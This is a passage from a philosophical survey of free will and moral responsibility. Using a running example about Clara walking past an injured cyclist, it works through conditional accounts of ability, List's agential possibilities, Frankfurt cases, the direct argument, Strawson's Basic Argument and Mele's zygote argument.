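Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees with Lewis's main point that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that his view of laws does not let him rule out that we have this ability, and that he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to do so. Lewis left an outline of a different account when he died in 2001. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain that, on this account, a person is able to do something if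 there is no obstacle to her doing it, meaning nothing that would robustly prevent it.

### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

On the traditional conditional account, "Clara could have helped" means "Clara would have helped if she had chosen to". According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), defenders from G. E. Moore in 1912 to A. J. Ayer in 1954 made this account popular, but John Austin and Keith Lehrer later exposed its flaws.

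Determinism does not rule out this kind of ability, because the sentence concerns a situation in which Clara chooses differently. The account also blocks the consequence argument. If Clara had tried to change the past or the laws, she would have failed, so N *H* and N *L* are true. But if she had tried to help, she would have succeeded, so N *P* is false.

The standard counterexample is someone who is unable to make the choice. Suppose the cyclist is bleeding and Clara has such a severe phobia of blood that she cannot bring herself to choose to go near him. Her legs and hands work, so she would still have helped if she had chosen to. Yet most people would say that she could not have helped. Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, makes the same objection with an agent whose obsession leaves her unable even to try anything else.

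List adds a logical test adapted from Lehrer. The statements "Clara does not try to help" and "If Clara does not try to help, she cannot help" together imply that Clara cannot help, but they do not imply that she would fail if she tried. So "can help" does not mean the same thing as "would succeed if she tried".

Some compatibilists instead treat abilities as dispositions. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry, and a person may likewise be disposed to succeed at something whenever she tries in suitable circumstances. List objects that a person can have this disposition but lack the relevant ability. A pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly may freeze at an audition. She still has her general skill, but she cannot play well at that moment.

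Compatibilists can improve the account by also requiring that the agent's choice be responsive to reasons. The Clara with the phobia would not choose to help however strong her reasons were, but the Clara in a hurry might have stopped if she had seen that the cyclist was badly hurt. This explains why people would excuse the Clara with the phobia and blame the one in a hurry, and it is compatible with determinism. It will not satisfy van Inwagen, who asks whether Clara could have helped given exactly the reasons and past she had.

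### Options inside a planning process

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, starts from how an agent uses the idea of "could" while making a decision. He compares this to a simple planning program that begins with its present situation, a goal and a list of actions. The program marks every situation that one action would produce, then every situation that a further action would produce from there, and continues until it finds a route to the goal.

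Suppose Clara's mind contains a process of this kind. It marks "help" and "walk on" as available. It predicts that helping would make her late and that walking on would leave the cyclist on the ground, ranks these outcomes, and selects walking on. Every step may be deterministic, but the process still has to evaluate helping, because it selects an option by comparing the two.

Yudkowsky treats "could" as the label that an agent's decision process attaches to whatever the agent can reach by some action. A man with no wish to die can truthfully say that he could jump off a cliff, meaning that he would fall if he chose to jump, even though it is physically impossible for him to choose to. Yudkowsky argues that people see a conflict with determinism because they mistake this label for a feature of the physical world. In *Timeless Control*, he adds that even in a deterministic world, if a person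 who dropped a glass of water had held on to it, the water would not have spilled.

This explains well why people who are deciding see several options as open, and why they would still do so if they were certain that determinism is true. But van Inwagen could accept this explanation and still deny that Clara was able to help. Yudkowsky's "could" also includes an unstated "if I wanted to", which brings back the problem of the phobia, because Clara may label helping as an option even if she is unable to choose it. A program that plans car journeys labels its options in the same way, but no one holds it morally responsible for the route.

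### Alternatives at the level of agents

List wants to show that Clara could have helped, without adding any "if". His proposal depends on describing her at two levels. A *microstate* is a complete physical description of Clara and her surroundings. An *agent-level state* is a coarser description of the kind a psychologist might use, such as "deliberating". Suppose there are four possible microstates, and the laws of physics allow only one outcome from each.

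| Microstate | Agent-level state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deliberating | helps |
| 2 | deliberating | walks on |
| 3 | panicking | walks on |
| 4 | panicking | walks on |

The physics in this example is deterministic, but if we know only that Clara is deliberating, either helping or walking on can follow. List therefore distinguishes *physical possibility*, which depends on the exact microstate, from *agential possibility*, which depends on the agent-level state. If Clara is in microstate 2, helping is physically impossible for her but agentially possible.

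LSE's summary of List's paper, under the same title (2015), identifies two conditions that allow Clara to have done otherwise even though her microstate fixes her decision. First, her agent-level state cannot change without some change in her microstate, which philosophers call supervenience. Second, different microstates can count as the same agent-level state, which philosophers call multiple realisability. If "deliberating" corresponded to only one microstate, it could have only one outcome.

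The table also shows how List can deal with the phobia. Both microstates in which Clara panics lead to her walking on, so helping is not even agentially possible. His proposal would fail if every agent-level state were like panicking, with only one possible outcome. List accepts that scientific discoveries could force us to give up his view.

An obvious objection is that these alternatives exist only because the description leaves out detail. "Spinning in the air" is compatible with a coin landing heads or tails, but the coin's exact speed and rotation may determine which way it lands. Similarly, "deliberating" leaves two outcomes open only because it doesn't specify whether Clara is in microstate 1 or 2. Someone who knew the microstate would know that she was going to walk on.

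List replies that agential possibilities are not a product of ignorance, because our best theories of human behaviour need them. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024), political scientists explaining a vote suppose that the voter had several options, evaluated them, and chose one on that basis. Without the options there would be no choice to explain, and we would have to describe people as we describe air molecules. Adding physical detail would replace this explanation with one of a different kind. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* argues that because these theories are indispensable, we should accept that the choices they describe are real. This argument applies to Clara but not to the coin, which has no goals and makes no choices.

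Critics doubt that the two levels are so independent. List had said that his view would be refuted if physical determinism implied that agents cannot do otherwise at their own level. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, tries to show that it does imply this, using a simple probabilistic model built on assumptions he thinks List is committed to. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, objects that List fails to engage with the traditional problem. *No Easy Compatibilism* criticises List along with two other philosophers who hope to reconcile freedom with determinism without the usual step of denying that the past or the laws are fixed.

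In the table, if Clara was in microstate 2, she could have helped only by being in microstate 1 instead. With the same laws, that would have required a different past, so List's alternative needs the kind of difference that Lewis's opponents refuse to allow. A social scientist who lists Clara's options does not mean that she might have taken either one given the exact position of every particle. List has a strong case that explanations of behaviour need alternatives, but his case that incompatibilists were asking about these alternatives is weaker.

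### Frankfurt's controller

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt tried to show that the dispute about ability is irrelevant to responsibility. He argued against the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which states that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. His example concerned a man called Jones, but it works equally well with Clara.

Suppose a neuroscientist called Black wants Clara to walk on. He has secretly put a device in her brain, and if he sees that she is going to decide to help, he will use it to make her decide to walk on. But Clara decides to walk on for her own reasons, so Black never uses the device. She seems as much to blame as she would have been without him. Yet with Black ready to intervene, it seems she could not have done otherwise. If so, the principle is false, and Clara could be responsible even if the consequence argument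 is sound.

The example depends on Black being able to predict Clara's decision. If he waits until she has decided to help, he is too late to stop her from deciding otherwise. If he uses the device without waiting, the decision is his and she is not to blame for it. He therefore needs an early sign of what she is about to choose, such as a pattern of brain activity. The brain recordings described earlier are far too inaccurate for this, but a thought experiment can assume that Black has a perfect scanner.

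Robert Kane and David Widerker argued that the example fails even with a perfect scanner, and Ginet made a similar objection. They asked whether the sign guarantees the decision. If it does, something before the decision already determines that Clara will decide to walk on. An incompatibilist will then deny that she is responsible, whether or not Black is there, so the example assumes that responsibility is compatible with determinism. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Clara can show the sign for walking on and still decide to help. Black will not have intervened, so she will have had an alternative.

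John Martin Fischer replies that an example with a reliable sign can still be useful. Frankfurt can first show that Black's presence makes no difference to whether Clara is responsible, without begging the question by assuming that she is responsible in a deterministic world. This result suggests that a lack of alternatives does not by itself excuse anyone. Frankfurt then needs a separate argument to show that determinism does not excuse her for some other reason, so the example cannot establish compatibilism alone.

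Other defenders changed the example so that Black no longer needs to know what Clara will decide. Suppose she can decide to help only if she first thinks hard about the cyclist's pain, and that she would still be free to walk on after doing so. Black's device takes over if she starts to think hard about it. She never does, and walks on. Nothing guarantees her decision in advance, but she cannot reach the point of deciding to help. Critics answer that she still had an alternative, since she could have thought harder about the cyclist's pain. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and considers them too slight to be the basis of responsibility. His reply is less convincing here than in the original example, because we often blame people for failing to think about someone's pain.

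The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin objects that Black has the power to remove Clara's ability but never does so. In her view, Clara still has the ability, though she is in constant danger of losing it. Defenders of Frankfurt can answer that an ability is worth little if Black would take it away whenever Clara began to use it.

Frankfurt proposed replacing the principle with a narrower one, on which a person is not responsible for an act if she did it *only because* she could not have done otherwise. Black does not excuse Clara under this principle, since she would have walked on for the same reasons if he had never existed. But if determinism is true, earlier causes actually produced her decision, as Black did not. An incompatibilist can therefore stop requiring alternatives and still object to where the decision came from. This objection uses a rule like Beta, but one that transfers a lack of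 responsibility instead of a lack of choice.

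## Tracing the causes of a decision back to conception and beyond

Clara walked past the fallen cyclist because she was in a hurry. She was in a hurry because she is ambitious and had taken on too much work, and she is ambitious partly because of the family she grew up in. Nobody forced her to walk on, and perhaps she was able to help. An incompatibilist can still object that the causes of her decision lead back to things she was not responsible for.

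### How a lack of responsibility might spread

Van Inwagen made this objection exact in what philosophers call the *direct argument*. It goes straight from determinism to the absence of responsibility, without asking whether anyone could have done otherwise. Let "NR *p*" mean that *p* is true and that nobody is, or ever has been, even partly morally responsible for it. The argument uses two rules:

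- Rule A: from □*p*, infer NR *p*.
- Rule B: from NR *p* and NR (*p* → *q*), infer NR *q*.

Rule A is hard to dispute, since nobody is responsible for the fact that 49 × 18 = 882. *Semi-Compatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility* (Ravizza, 1994) gives van Inwagen's example for Rule B. Nobody is responsible for the fact that a cobra bites John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that if it bites him, he dies that day. It seems to follow that nobody is responsible for his dying that day.

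If NR replaces N in the seven lines of the consequence argument, the premises become that nobody is responsible for the state of the world before there were people, or for the laws of nature. The conclusion is then that nobody, including Clara, is even partly responsible for her walking on.

Rule B expresses the idea behind premise 4, that a lack of responsibility for causes extends to whatever they make inevitable. Van Inwagen accepts that it is hard to see how to derive the rule from more basic ones. He defends it as plausible and challenges critics to find a counterexample that people can judge without first deciding whether determinism rules out responsibility.

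Ravizza responded with a counterexample. Betty, a double agent, sets off dynamite near the top of a mountain, starting an avalanche that crushes an enemy base. Her commanders doubted her loyalty, so they had hidden another soldier, Ralph, just below her, with orders to start an avalanche if she did not. Betty is not responsible for Ralph's presence, or for the fact that if he is there, the base will be destroyed. Yet she is at least partly responsible for its destruction, since she caused it and Ralph did nothing. This refutes a version of Rule B that applies to one person at a time, which is how premise 4 works. It does not refute Rule B itself, because the commanders may be responsible for Ralph's presence.

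Ravizza therefore also used a case without Ralph or the commanders, which *Transfer Principles and Moral Responsibility* (Stump and Fischer 2000) retells. As Betty sets off her explosives, a goat kicks a boulder loose and starts a second avalanche. Either avalanche alone would have destroyed the camp, and both contribute. Nobody is responsible for the goat's kick, or for the fact that if the goat kicks the boulder, an avalanche destroys the camp. Rule B implies that nobody is even partly responsible for the camp's destruction, but Betty clearly is.

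Ted Warfield tried to repair the rule by requiring *p* to logically guarantee *q*. The new rule does not apply to the goat's kick, which does not logically guarantee the destruction of the camp. Under determinism, however, the past and the laws together do logically guarantee Clara's decision. Stump and Fischer reply that the laws and the conditions on the mountain just before the impact could also logically guarantee the destruction of the camp, even if Betty's own choice was undetermined. A complete description of the mountain at that moment would include Betty's avalanche, for which she is partly responsible, so the example works better if the description covers only the goat's avalanche and the absence of anything that could stop it.

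Stump and Fischer agree that Warfield's rule cannot prove incompatibilism, although one of them is an incompatibilist and the other is not. But Stump doubts that the goat example defeats van Inwagen's original argument, since Rule B fails only when two causes act at once, and ordinary decisions may not have two such causes. The cases do differ, because the goat's avalanche reaches the camp without going through Betty, whereas the remote past leads to Clara's walking on only through her own decision.

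An incompatibilist could therefore limit Rule B to cases with a single route. The snakebite would then give the rule less support, because nobody makes a decision on the route from the cobra to John's death, whereas Clara makes one before she walks on. Compatibilists think responsibility can begin with that decision. Beck defends the more modest claim in the title of *The Direct Argument Is a Prima Facie Threat to Compatibilism*, which compatibilists still have to answer.

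### The Basic Argument

The direct argument has no force if determinism is false. The philosopher Galen Strawson's *Basic Argument*, from *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), works either way. Its central idea is that nothing can cause itself, but people would have to cause themselves, at least in certain mental respects, to be truly responsible for what they do. The argument applies to Clara as follows.

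1. When Clara acts for a reason, she does what she does, in her circumstances, because of the way she is mentally.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could make that choice only in the light of preferences and values she already had.
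5. So she must also be ultimately responsible for those earlier preferences and values, which means that she must have chosen them too.
6. That earlier choice would have required still earlier preferences, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so Clara is not ultimately responsible for what she does.

Strawson's "ultimate responsibility" is desert-based responsibility, the kind that would make it intelligible to say that some people justly go to hell. His *The Bounds of Freedom* (2002) adds a plainer definition, under which punishment and reward can be fair without doing any practical good.

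Suppose that Clara deliberately made herself more ambitious at 20 because she already cared about success. She had come to value success at 14, after choosing competitive friends, and she chose those friends because she was already a competitive child. Each of these choices was her own, but each drew on preferences she already had. The first such choice must have been made by a child who had not chosen any of her preferences and owed them to heredity and early experience. A life with no beginning would have no first choice, but every choice in it would still depend on earlier preferences.

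Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he points out that what they try to change, and how far they succeed, depend on how they already are. Chance would not make them responsible either. If a random event in Clara's brain at 14 had made her more ambitious, she would be no more responsible for that event than for her genes. The Basic Argument therefore does not depend on premises 1 to 3 of the five-step argument.

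Strawson concludes that it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for the natural colour of their hair. He reports that in fifteen years of discussing the Basic Argument with students, only two rejected it. He also thinks that accepting it makes almost no difference to how choices feel. If you arrive at a shop to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note and find someone on the steps collecting for Oxfam, what you do next seems completely up to you, even if you believe the argument. Strawson thinks this conviction comes from being fully aware of the choice, but that this awareness cannot justify it, because which reason you act on still depends on the way you are.

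He regards step 1 as beyond dispute and says that opponents must resist step 2.

### The same chain in biology

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky uses biological evidence to trace the causes of an act back in time. He starts with the brain activity just before the act and asks what caused it. Smells and sights in the preceding minutes may have affected it, and so may hormone levels that morning. Stress or learning over the preceding months can change the brain's connections. He then goes back through adolescence, when the frontal cortex was still maturing, and childhood to the womb, where a mother's stress hormones can reach the fetus, and to the person's genes. He continues to the ancestors whose way of life shaped the culture in which the person grew up, and to the evolution of the species.

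Sapolsky's account supplies detail that Strawson's argument leaves abstract. Strawson's argument would apply to any being that acts for reasons, whatever it is made of, whereas Sapolsky's depends on what scientists have found. Sapolsky grants that no single science disproves free will, but he argues that together they leave no room for it. He challenges his opponents to show him a neuron whose activity did not depend on its biological history.

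Most of the evidence concerns average differences between groups, and some of the effects are small. Genetic scores, for example, are poor predictors of what any one person will do. The unexplained variation helps a defender of desert less than one might expect, because it may be due to chance or to further causes that the person did not choose. But even a complete causal history would only establish premises 1 to 3. Compatibilists can accept every cause Sapolsky cites and still ask why having causes should stop a person from deserving blame. To answer them, he needs something like premise 4 or Strawson's step 2.

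### Choices that form the self

Robert Kane tries to stop the regress with the torn choices described earlier, in which a person has reasons for both courses and nothing determines which one they choose. Suppose that at 19 Clara was torn between sitting an exam and staying with a sick friend, and she sat the exam. Her character up to then does not fully explain her choice, so on Kane's view she can be ultimately responsible for it. The choice also helped make her the person she is at 35, so she can be responsible for walking past the cyclist even if she felt no conflict at the time.

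Strawson takes Kane to accept step 2. Hartman doubts this in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, because Kane does not trace responsibility for every free act back to an earlier one. Hartman's reading makes better sense of Kane's proposal, in which a few self-forming choices are exempt from step 2 and help people to satisfy it afterwards.

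Strawson objects that the exemption depends on chance. Clara's existing character gave her both conflicting desires and influenced how hard she tried to act on each. If the rest was undetermined, he asks why the outcome was not just good or bad luck for her. Another Clara, identical up to that moment, might have stayed with her friend and grown into someone who stops for cyclists. It is hard to see what the first Clara did to deserve the difference. Strawson adds that if responsibility requires determinism to be false, nobody can know whether anyone is responsible, because he thinks nobody can show that determinism is false.

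The philosopher C. A. Campbell offered a different solution, in which the self that decides is separate from a person's character and desires. Clara's character inclines her to walk on, but her self can overrule it. Strawson replies that this self must also have some nature that explains why it decides as it does, and that it did not choose that nature, so the regress that applied to her character now applies to her self.

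### No first mammal

Daniel Dennett suspected that the demand for a first responsible act was flawed. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he compared it to an argument he took from the philosopher David Sanford.

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. There have been only finitely many mammals.
3. If there has ever been a mammal, line 1 requires there to have been infinitely many.
4. So there have never been any mammals.

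Mammals exist, so line 1 must be false, even though nobody can point to the first mammal. Mammals evolved from reptile-like ancestors through many small changes, and no single birth separates the two groups. Dennett suggests that a person can likewise develop from an infant responsible for nothing into an adult responsible for a great deal, with no single moment when responsibility begins.

Hartman describes how this might happen. A child gradually acquires *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. She is only very slightly responsible for her first acts with this capacity. Those acts help to form her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for it too, and this makes her more responsible for what she does next. Eventually, if all goes well, she becomes fully responsible. Strawson argues that responsibility can only come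 from earlier responsibility, but in Hartman's account it emerges from conditions for which nobody was responsible.

Kershnar and Kelly, in *Responsibility-Foundation*, object that responsibility still has to come from somewhere first. If Clara was not at all responsible for her first act, and her later acts could only inherit responsibility from earlier ones, repeating the cycle would add none. They consider two possible sources, a person's psychology and her decisions. They think a psychology is not enough by itself, because an adult who came into existence a second ago would not deserve blame for her first act. A decision is not enough either, because one that comes from nowhere is not really hers, and one that comes from a psychology she is not responsible for leaves her in the same position as the newly created adult. They also find it hard to see how the two together could introduce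 responsibility if neither can alone.

This last step is the weakest. Neither an offer nor a willingness to accept one is enough to bind anyone to a contract, but an offer and an acceptance together are. Responsibility might also require a combination of capacities and choices, none of which is enough alone. But the mammal example does not prove that responsibility works this way. Biologists can say what makes an animal a mammal, such as hair and milk, and these features can evolve gradually in animals whose ancestors lacked them. Dennett and Hartman need whatever makes people deserve praise or blame to arise in a similar way, which Strawson denies.

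### Luck in who one is

Hartman also objects to Strawson's reasons for accepting step 2, which come mainly from common sense. Strawson quotes Kant, who held that a person must have made himself good or evil by his own free choice, and John Patten, then the British education minister, who thought it self-evident that people choose whether to be good or bad as they grow up.

Hartman replies that common sense also contains the opposite idea. He uses three pairs of people who differ only by luck:

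- Two drivers are equally reckless, but a pedestrian is in the path of only one of them, who kills him.
- Two judges would both take a bribe, but only one of them gets the chance.
- Two citizens would both help a beggar if they had had a good upbringing, but only one had one, and only he helps.

The last case involves *constitutive luck*, which is luck in the traits and dispositions a person has. People give more blame to the driver who kills than to the other driver, and more praise to the citizen who helps than to the one who does not. They also believe that nobody should get credit or blame for what is outside their control, which conflicts with the first belief. If the first is right, a person can deserve praise for an act that came from traits he did not choose, and step 2 is false. Hartman therefore argues that Strawson cannot settle the matter by appealing to common sense.

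Hartman also explains why step 2 seems plausible. Philosophers tend to think of examples such as Susan Wolf's JoJo. JoJo's father is a sadistic dictator who raises his son to admire him, and as an adult JoJo has people tortured on a whim. Most philosophers hesitate to blame him fully. Hartman thinks it is tempting but too sweeping to conclude that any trait a person did not choose reduces blame. JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to see how much moral reasons matter. Other unchosen traits, such as a liking for green curry, don't affect this ability, and some, including the capacity to understand reasons at all, are part of what makes responsibility possible.

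Hartman concedes that explaining why step 2 is appealing does not show that it is false. A sceptic can also point out that Clara did nothing to earn her moral understanding, just as JoJo did nothing to lose his. Her understanding explains why others can reasonably expect more of her. It is less clear that this makes it fair for her, but not him, to suffer for a wrong, since the difference in their understanding is a matter of luck.

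### Whether blame needs this much

Many compatibilists accept that nobody is ultimately responsible for their own character, but deny that this matters. *The Bounds of Freedom* describes a version of this view in which a normal adult is fully responsible if she knows what she is doing and acts under no compulsion. Clara meets this standard, regardless of how she became ambitious.

Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, gives a reason to think that ultimate responsibility is not even worth having. If Clara had chosen all her values, she would have made the first choice without any values, and so without any reason to prefer kindness to cruelty. Even if she happened to choose kindness, it is hard to see why she should get moral credit for an arbitrary choice. Klemick prefers a more modest kind of self-creation, in which people strengthen some of their existing concerns by acting on them.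 Clara already cared about her work, and she came to care about it more by working late.

Strawson can agree that the self-creating Clara makes no sense. He compares ultimate responsibility to a round square, which people must understand well enough to see that it cannot exist. The impossibility of ultimate responsibility does not show that anyone can deserve punishment without it. Strawson grants that people are fully responsible in a sense that compatibilists have described well, but he denies that this kind of responsibility could make suffering just when the suffering does no good. When his imagined critic insists that it could, Strawson answers that the two of them may have "reached the end of argument".

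Part of the disagreement is about what blame involves. If blaming Clara means telling her that she acted badly and expecting her to do better, step 2 requires far too much, and responsibility sceptics can blame her too. If it means that she deserves to suffer even when nobody benefits, compatibilists have to explain why that is fair to someone whose character began with things she did not choose, and pointing out that she is a normal adult does not explain it.

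### Many causes and the present self

In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky rejects the search for a decision's ultimate source because it assumes that a decision has only one true cause. He describes a person who hesitates outside a burning orphanage and then runs in to rescue a toddler. The rescuer might not have gone in if their parents had not taught them to help others, but that does not mean the parents made the decision instead. Events have many causes, and President Kennedy's assassination depended even on no asteroid having struck Lee Harvey Oswald beforehand. The rescuer's upbringing and the rescuer's decision can therefore both be causes of the rescue.

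Yudkowsky adds that the present self *screens off* the past. Once we know everything about a person's present state, learning how they came to be in it doesn't help us predict what they will do. If different parents had produced someone with exactly the same brain, and that person had been in front of the same orphanage, the rescue would still have happened. This is true even if the past completely determined the present state.

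With the grievance counter, the past affects the agent's next action only through the counter's current number. Whichever history brought it to 2, one more insult leads to a blow. If someone had reset the counter to 0 just before that insult, there would have been no blow, even though everything before the reset was the same.

Yudkowsky's claim needs to include both the person and their present surroundings. The counter in the neighbour's five-line script reaches 2 twice, and is followed by a kindness the first time and an insult the second. Someone who knew only that the counter was at 2 could still learn from the history whether a kindness or an insult was coming.

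*Timeless Control* makes a stronger claim, that nobody can calculate the future from the past without also calculating something that looks exactly like the present. The counter is sometimes an exception. After three insults in a row it is at 3 wherever it started, so a predictor who knows that three insults are coming can skip the states in between. Screening off does not depend on this claim, because the counter still has to pass through those states to reach 3, whether or not anyone calculates them.

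Yudkowsky also argues that no one can be the ultimate source of herself. A novelist controls everything about a character, including his past. To have the same control over herself, a person would have to write her whole life without that life having influenced her first. Yudkowsky imagines Jane, who travels back in time, builds herself out of atoms and arranges her own childhood. Even Jane is not her own ultimate source, because the childhood she arranges had already shaped her. The laws of physics, which she did not write, would presumably explain why this loop exists and not one with a different Jane. Kershnar and Kelly similarly argue that a man who traveled back in time and became his own father would be no more responsible for his character than anyone else.

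Yudkowsky and Strawson therefore agree that nobody can be the author of themselves. Strawson concludes that nobody has ultimate responsibility, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that the feeling of freedom was never evidence of ultimate authorship. In his view, a person has this feeling when she believes she could carry out any of several actions and is still judging which is best. One commenter on his post objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have this kind of local control.

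Screening off answers someone who says that Clara's parents made her decision and that she therefore did not, but it does not answer Strawson, because it is very close to his step 1, that people do what they do because of the way they are. It is also true of things nobody would blame, such as a row of dominoes, where the fall of each one screens off everything earlier in the row.

For forward-looking responsibility, the present state may be all that matters. Anyone who wants to prevent the next blow has to change the counter or stop the next insult, and the history is useful only as a guide to doing so. Desert, however, may depend on history, as ownership does. Two identical banknotes will buy the same things, but if one of them is stolen, the person holding it may not own it.

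Suppose that two men are in the same mental state, down to their memories. One became cruel through his own choices over many years. The other came into existence this morning with false memories of making such choices. They will act the same way in the same situation. If desert depends only on a person's present state, they deserve the same blame, and the chain back to conception does not matter. But if desert also depends on how a person came to be in that state, the chain may still matter, even though the present state screens it off from the decision. Philosophers test these two views by imagining agents whose states somebody else designed.

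## Agents designed before birth by someone who foresees their acts

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele's 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the present state of the universe that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote and does nothing more. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event.

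Mele does not say what the act is, so suppose that Ernie tells a lie that causes a colleague to lose her job. He is sane and well informed, he has excellent self-control, and nobody has coerced him. Any values he cannot give up play no part in his motives. He therefore meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Mele later adds that Diana planned all of Ernie's other acts too, so that nobody can say he is at least responsible for those.

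The *zygote argument* then runs as follows.

1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from the origin of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

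Mele supports premise 2 with a second deterministic universe, in which the same zygote forms in Mary at the same moment in the ordinary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* calls the man who grows from it Bernie. He lives exactly the life Ernie lives, including the lie. Neither man had any say in what produced his zygote, the rest of the universe at the time, or the laws of nature. If Ernie is not responsible for the lie, it is hard to see how Bernie could be.

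The argument reaches nearly the same conclusion as van Inwagen's direct argument, but without a general rule about how a lack of responsibility carries over from facts to their consequences. It needs only a judgment about one man's responsibility and the claim that everyone else in a deterministic world would be like him in that respect. Mele is undecided about premise 1, and so about the conclusion, but he sees no way to reject premise 2.

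### Starting with the parents

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer tells the story in the opposite order. John and Mary use contraception correctly, but it fails, and they have a son, Ernie. Thirty years later, in a deterministic universe, Ernie performs the act in question, and he can recognise and respond to reasons as compatibilists require. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible.

Fischer then changes only what the parents had in mind. In one version they wanted a baby, and in another they hoped for a particular sort of child. In a third, they had sex at that moment because they believed it would lead to Ernie's act, and they intended that it should. None of these changes seems to affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible. Fischer thinks replacing the two parents with one goddess should not affect it either.

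In his second example, a fertility clinic has too few zygotes for its patients. A random-number generator picks Mary, and a robot with no mental states implants the zygote while she sleeps. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has slipped into the clinic with detailed plans for Ernie's future, and leaves everything else the same. He can't see why the change should matter thirty years later.

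Fischer calls the result a stalemate and does not claim to have proved compatibilism. If we start with Diana, our doubts about Ernie's responsibility extend to ordinary people, but if we start with John and Mary, we can be as confident about Ernie as we are about ordinary people. The zygote argument gives no reason to prefer either starting point. The stalemate weakens Diana's story as a way to persuade the undecided. But his series of cases has a gap, because John and Mary only happen to be right about what their son will do, whereas Diana knows. Someone who thinks a maker's successful planning matters to responsibility could accept every step until the one that introduces Diana.

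### What Diana's part in the story does

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) asks what would explain Ernie's lack of responsibility. If the answer is determinism alone, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept premise 1. If it is determinism combined with Diana's planning, determinism alone may not rule out responsibility, and Bernie may be responsible.

The remaining answer is that Diana's planning alone excuses Ernie. If so, it should excuse him even in a world with some chance in it, so Kearns describes one. Every few seconds, there is a small chance that the way Diana made the zygote will incapacitate Ernie. This never happens, and he does everything she planned. Even if he is not responsible in this world, the comparison with Bernie no longer works, because it depended on the past and the laws of nature fixing everything both men do.

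A defender of the argument could decline to explain premise 1 and say that Ernie simply does not seem responsible. Kearns replies that this impression should survive when Diana's plan goes wrong. Suppose she miscalculates, and Ernie grows up sane and self-controlled but lives a life nothing like the one she intended. Causes determine his acts just as fully, yet Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would deny that he is free. The impression that Ernie is not responsible therefore seems to depend on the plan's success.

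Patrick Todd answers both Fischer and Kearns in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*. He argues that Diana can help us see that Ernie is unfree without being what makes him unfree, just as a stain on a microscope slide makes bacteria visible without putting them there. Todd can therefore agree with Fischer that Diana's intentions don't affect Ernie's responsibility. He thinks this is why what we learn about Ernie also applies to Bernie.

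Schlosser objects in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that we have a reason to distrust the impression that Ernie is unfree if the part of the story that produces it is not what makes it true. And if we conclude that determinism must be what makes Ernie unfree, we are assuming what the argument was supposed to show. The comparison with the stain supports this objection. Biologists trust stains because they can check for bacteria in other ways, but the only other ways to check whether Ernie is unfree are arguments such as the consequence argument, about which the two sides already disagree.

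### Whether Ernie differs from Bernie

Compatibilists who share the impression that Ernie is not responsible need to find a difference between him and Bernie. The obvious candidate is Diana's *effective intention*, meaning that she intended Ernie to lie and took steps that ensured he would. Some compatibilists hold that people deserve less blame for an act if somebody else intended it and intervened to bring it about, but not if that person merely let it happen. If a clerk leaves the safe unlocked in the hope that a colleague will rob the office, the thief seems no less to blame. But a woman whose mother trained her from childhood to shoplift seems less to blame than one who steals on a whim.

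The shoplifter is a poor comparison for Ernie, however, because her training left her with urges that make it harder for her to stop, whereas Ernie has exactly the same urges and abilities as Bernie. Any reason that would have persuaded Bernie to tell the truth would have persuaded Ernie too. If Ernie deserves less blame, it must be because of Diana's intention itself, not because he was less able to resist.

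Schlosser looks instead at how Ernie's zygote fits his surroundings. Diana can control thirty years of Ernie's life only if the zygote suits everything he will meet, so that he and his surroundings interact as planned at every step. Some circumstances form a person's character in childhood, some change it later in ways for which he is partly responsible, and others only bring out the character he already has. Schlosser holds a man responsible for breaking a promise if Diana only arranged the occasion and he was already the kind of person who would break it, but not if she arranged everything that formed and changed him.

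A relevant difference between Ernie and Bernie would help compatibilists more than rejecting premise 1 would. If the two are alike, an incompatibilist can always reply that ordinary life under determinism is as worrying as Ernie's, and a difference would block that reply. But claiming a difference has a serious drawback, because Bernie's zygote fits his surroundings exactly as Ernie's does, except that nobody planned it. Two men could then be alike in everything they have ever thought, felt and done, and only one of them would deserve blame, because of what a stranger intended before the other was conceived.

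Another objection starts from the same fact, that a zygote alone does not determine a life. In many deterministic universes, Diana could not secure the lie by arranging a zygote, because too much else affects what a man does at thirty. Suppose all other voters always split evenly, so that one voter decides every election. He has a dictator's power, but it comes from the strange distribution of votes and not from majority rule. On this view, Diana's control over Ernie likewise comes from equally strange starting conditions and not from determinism.

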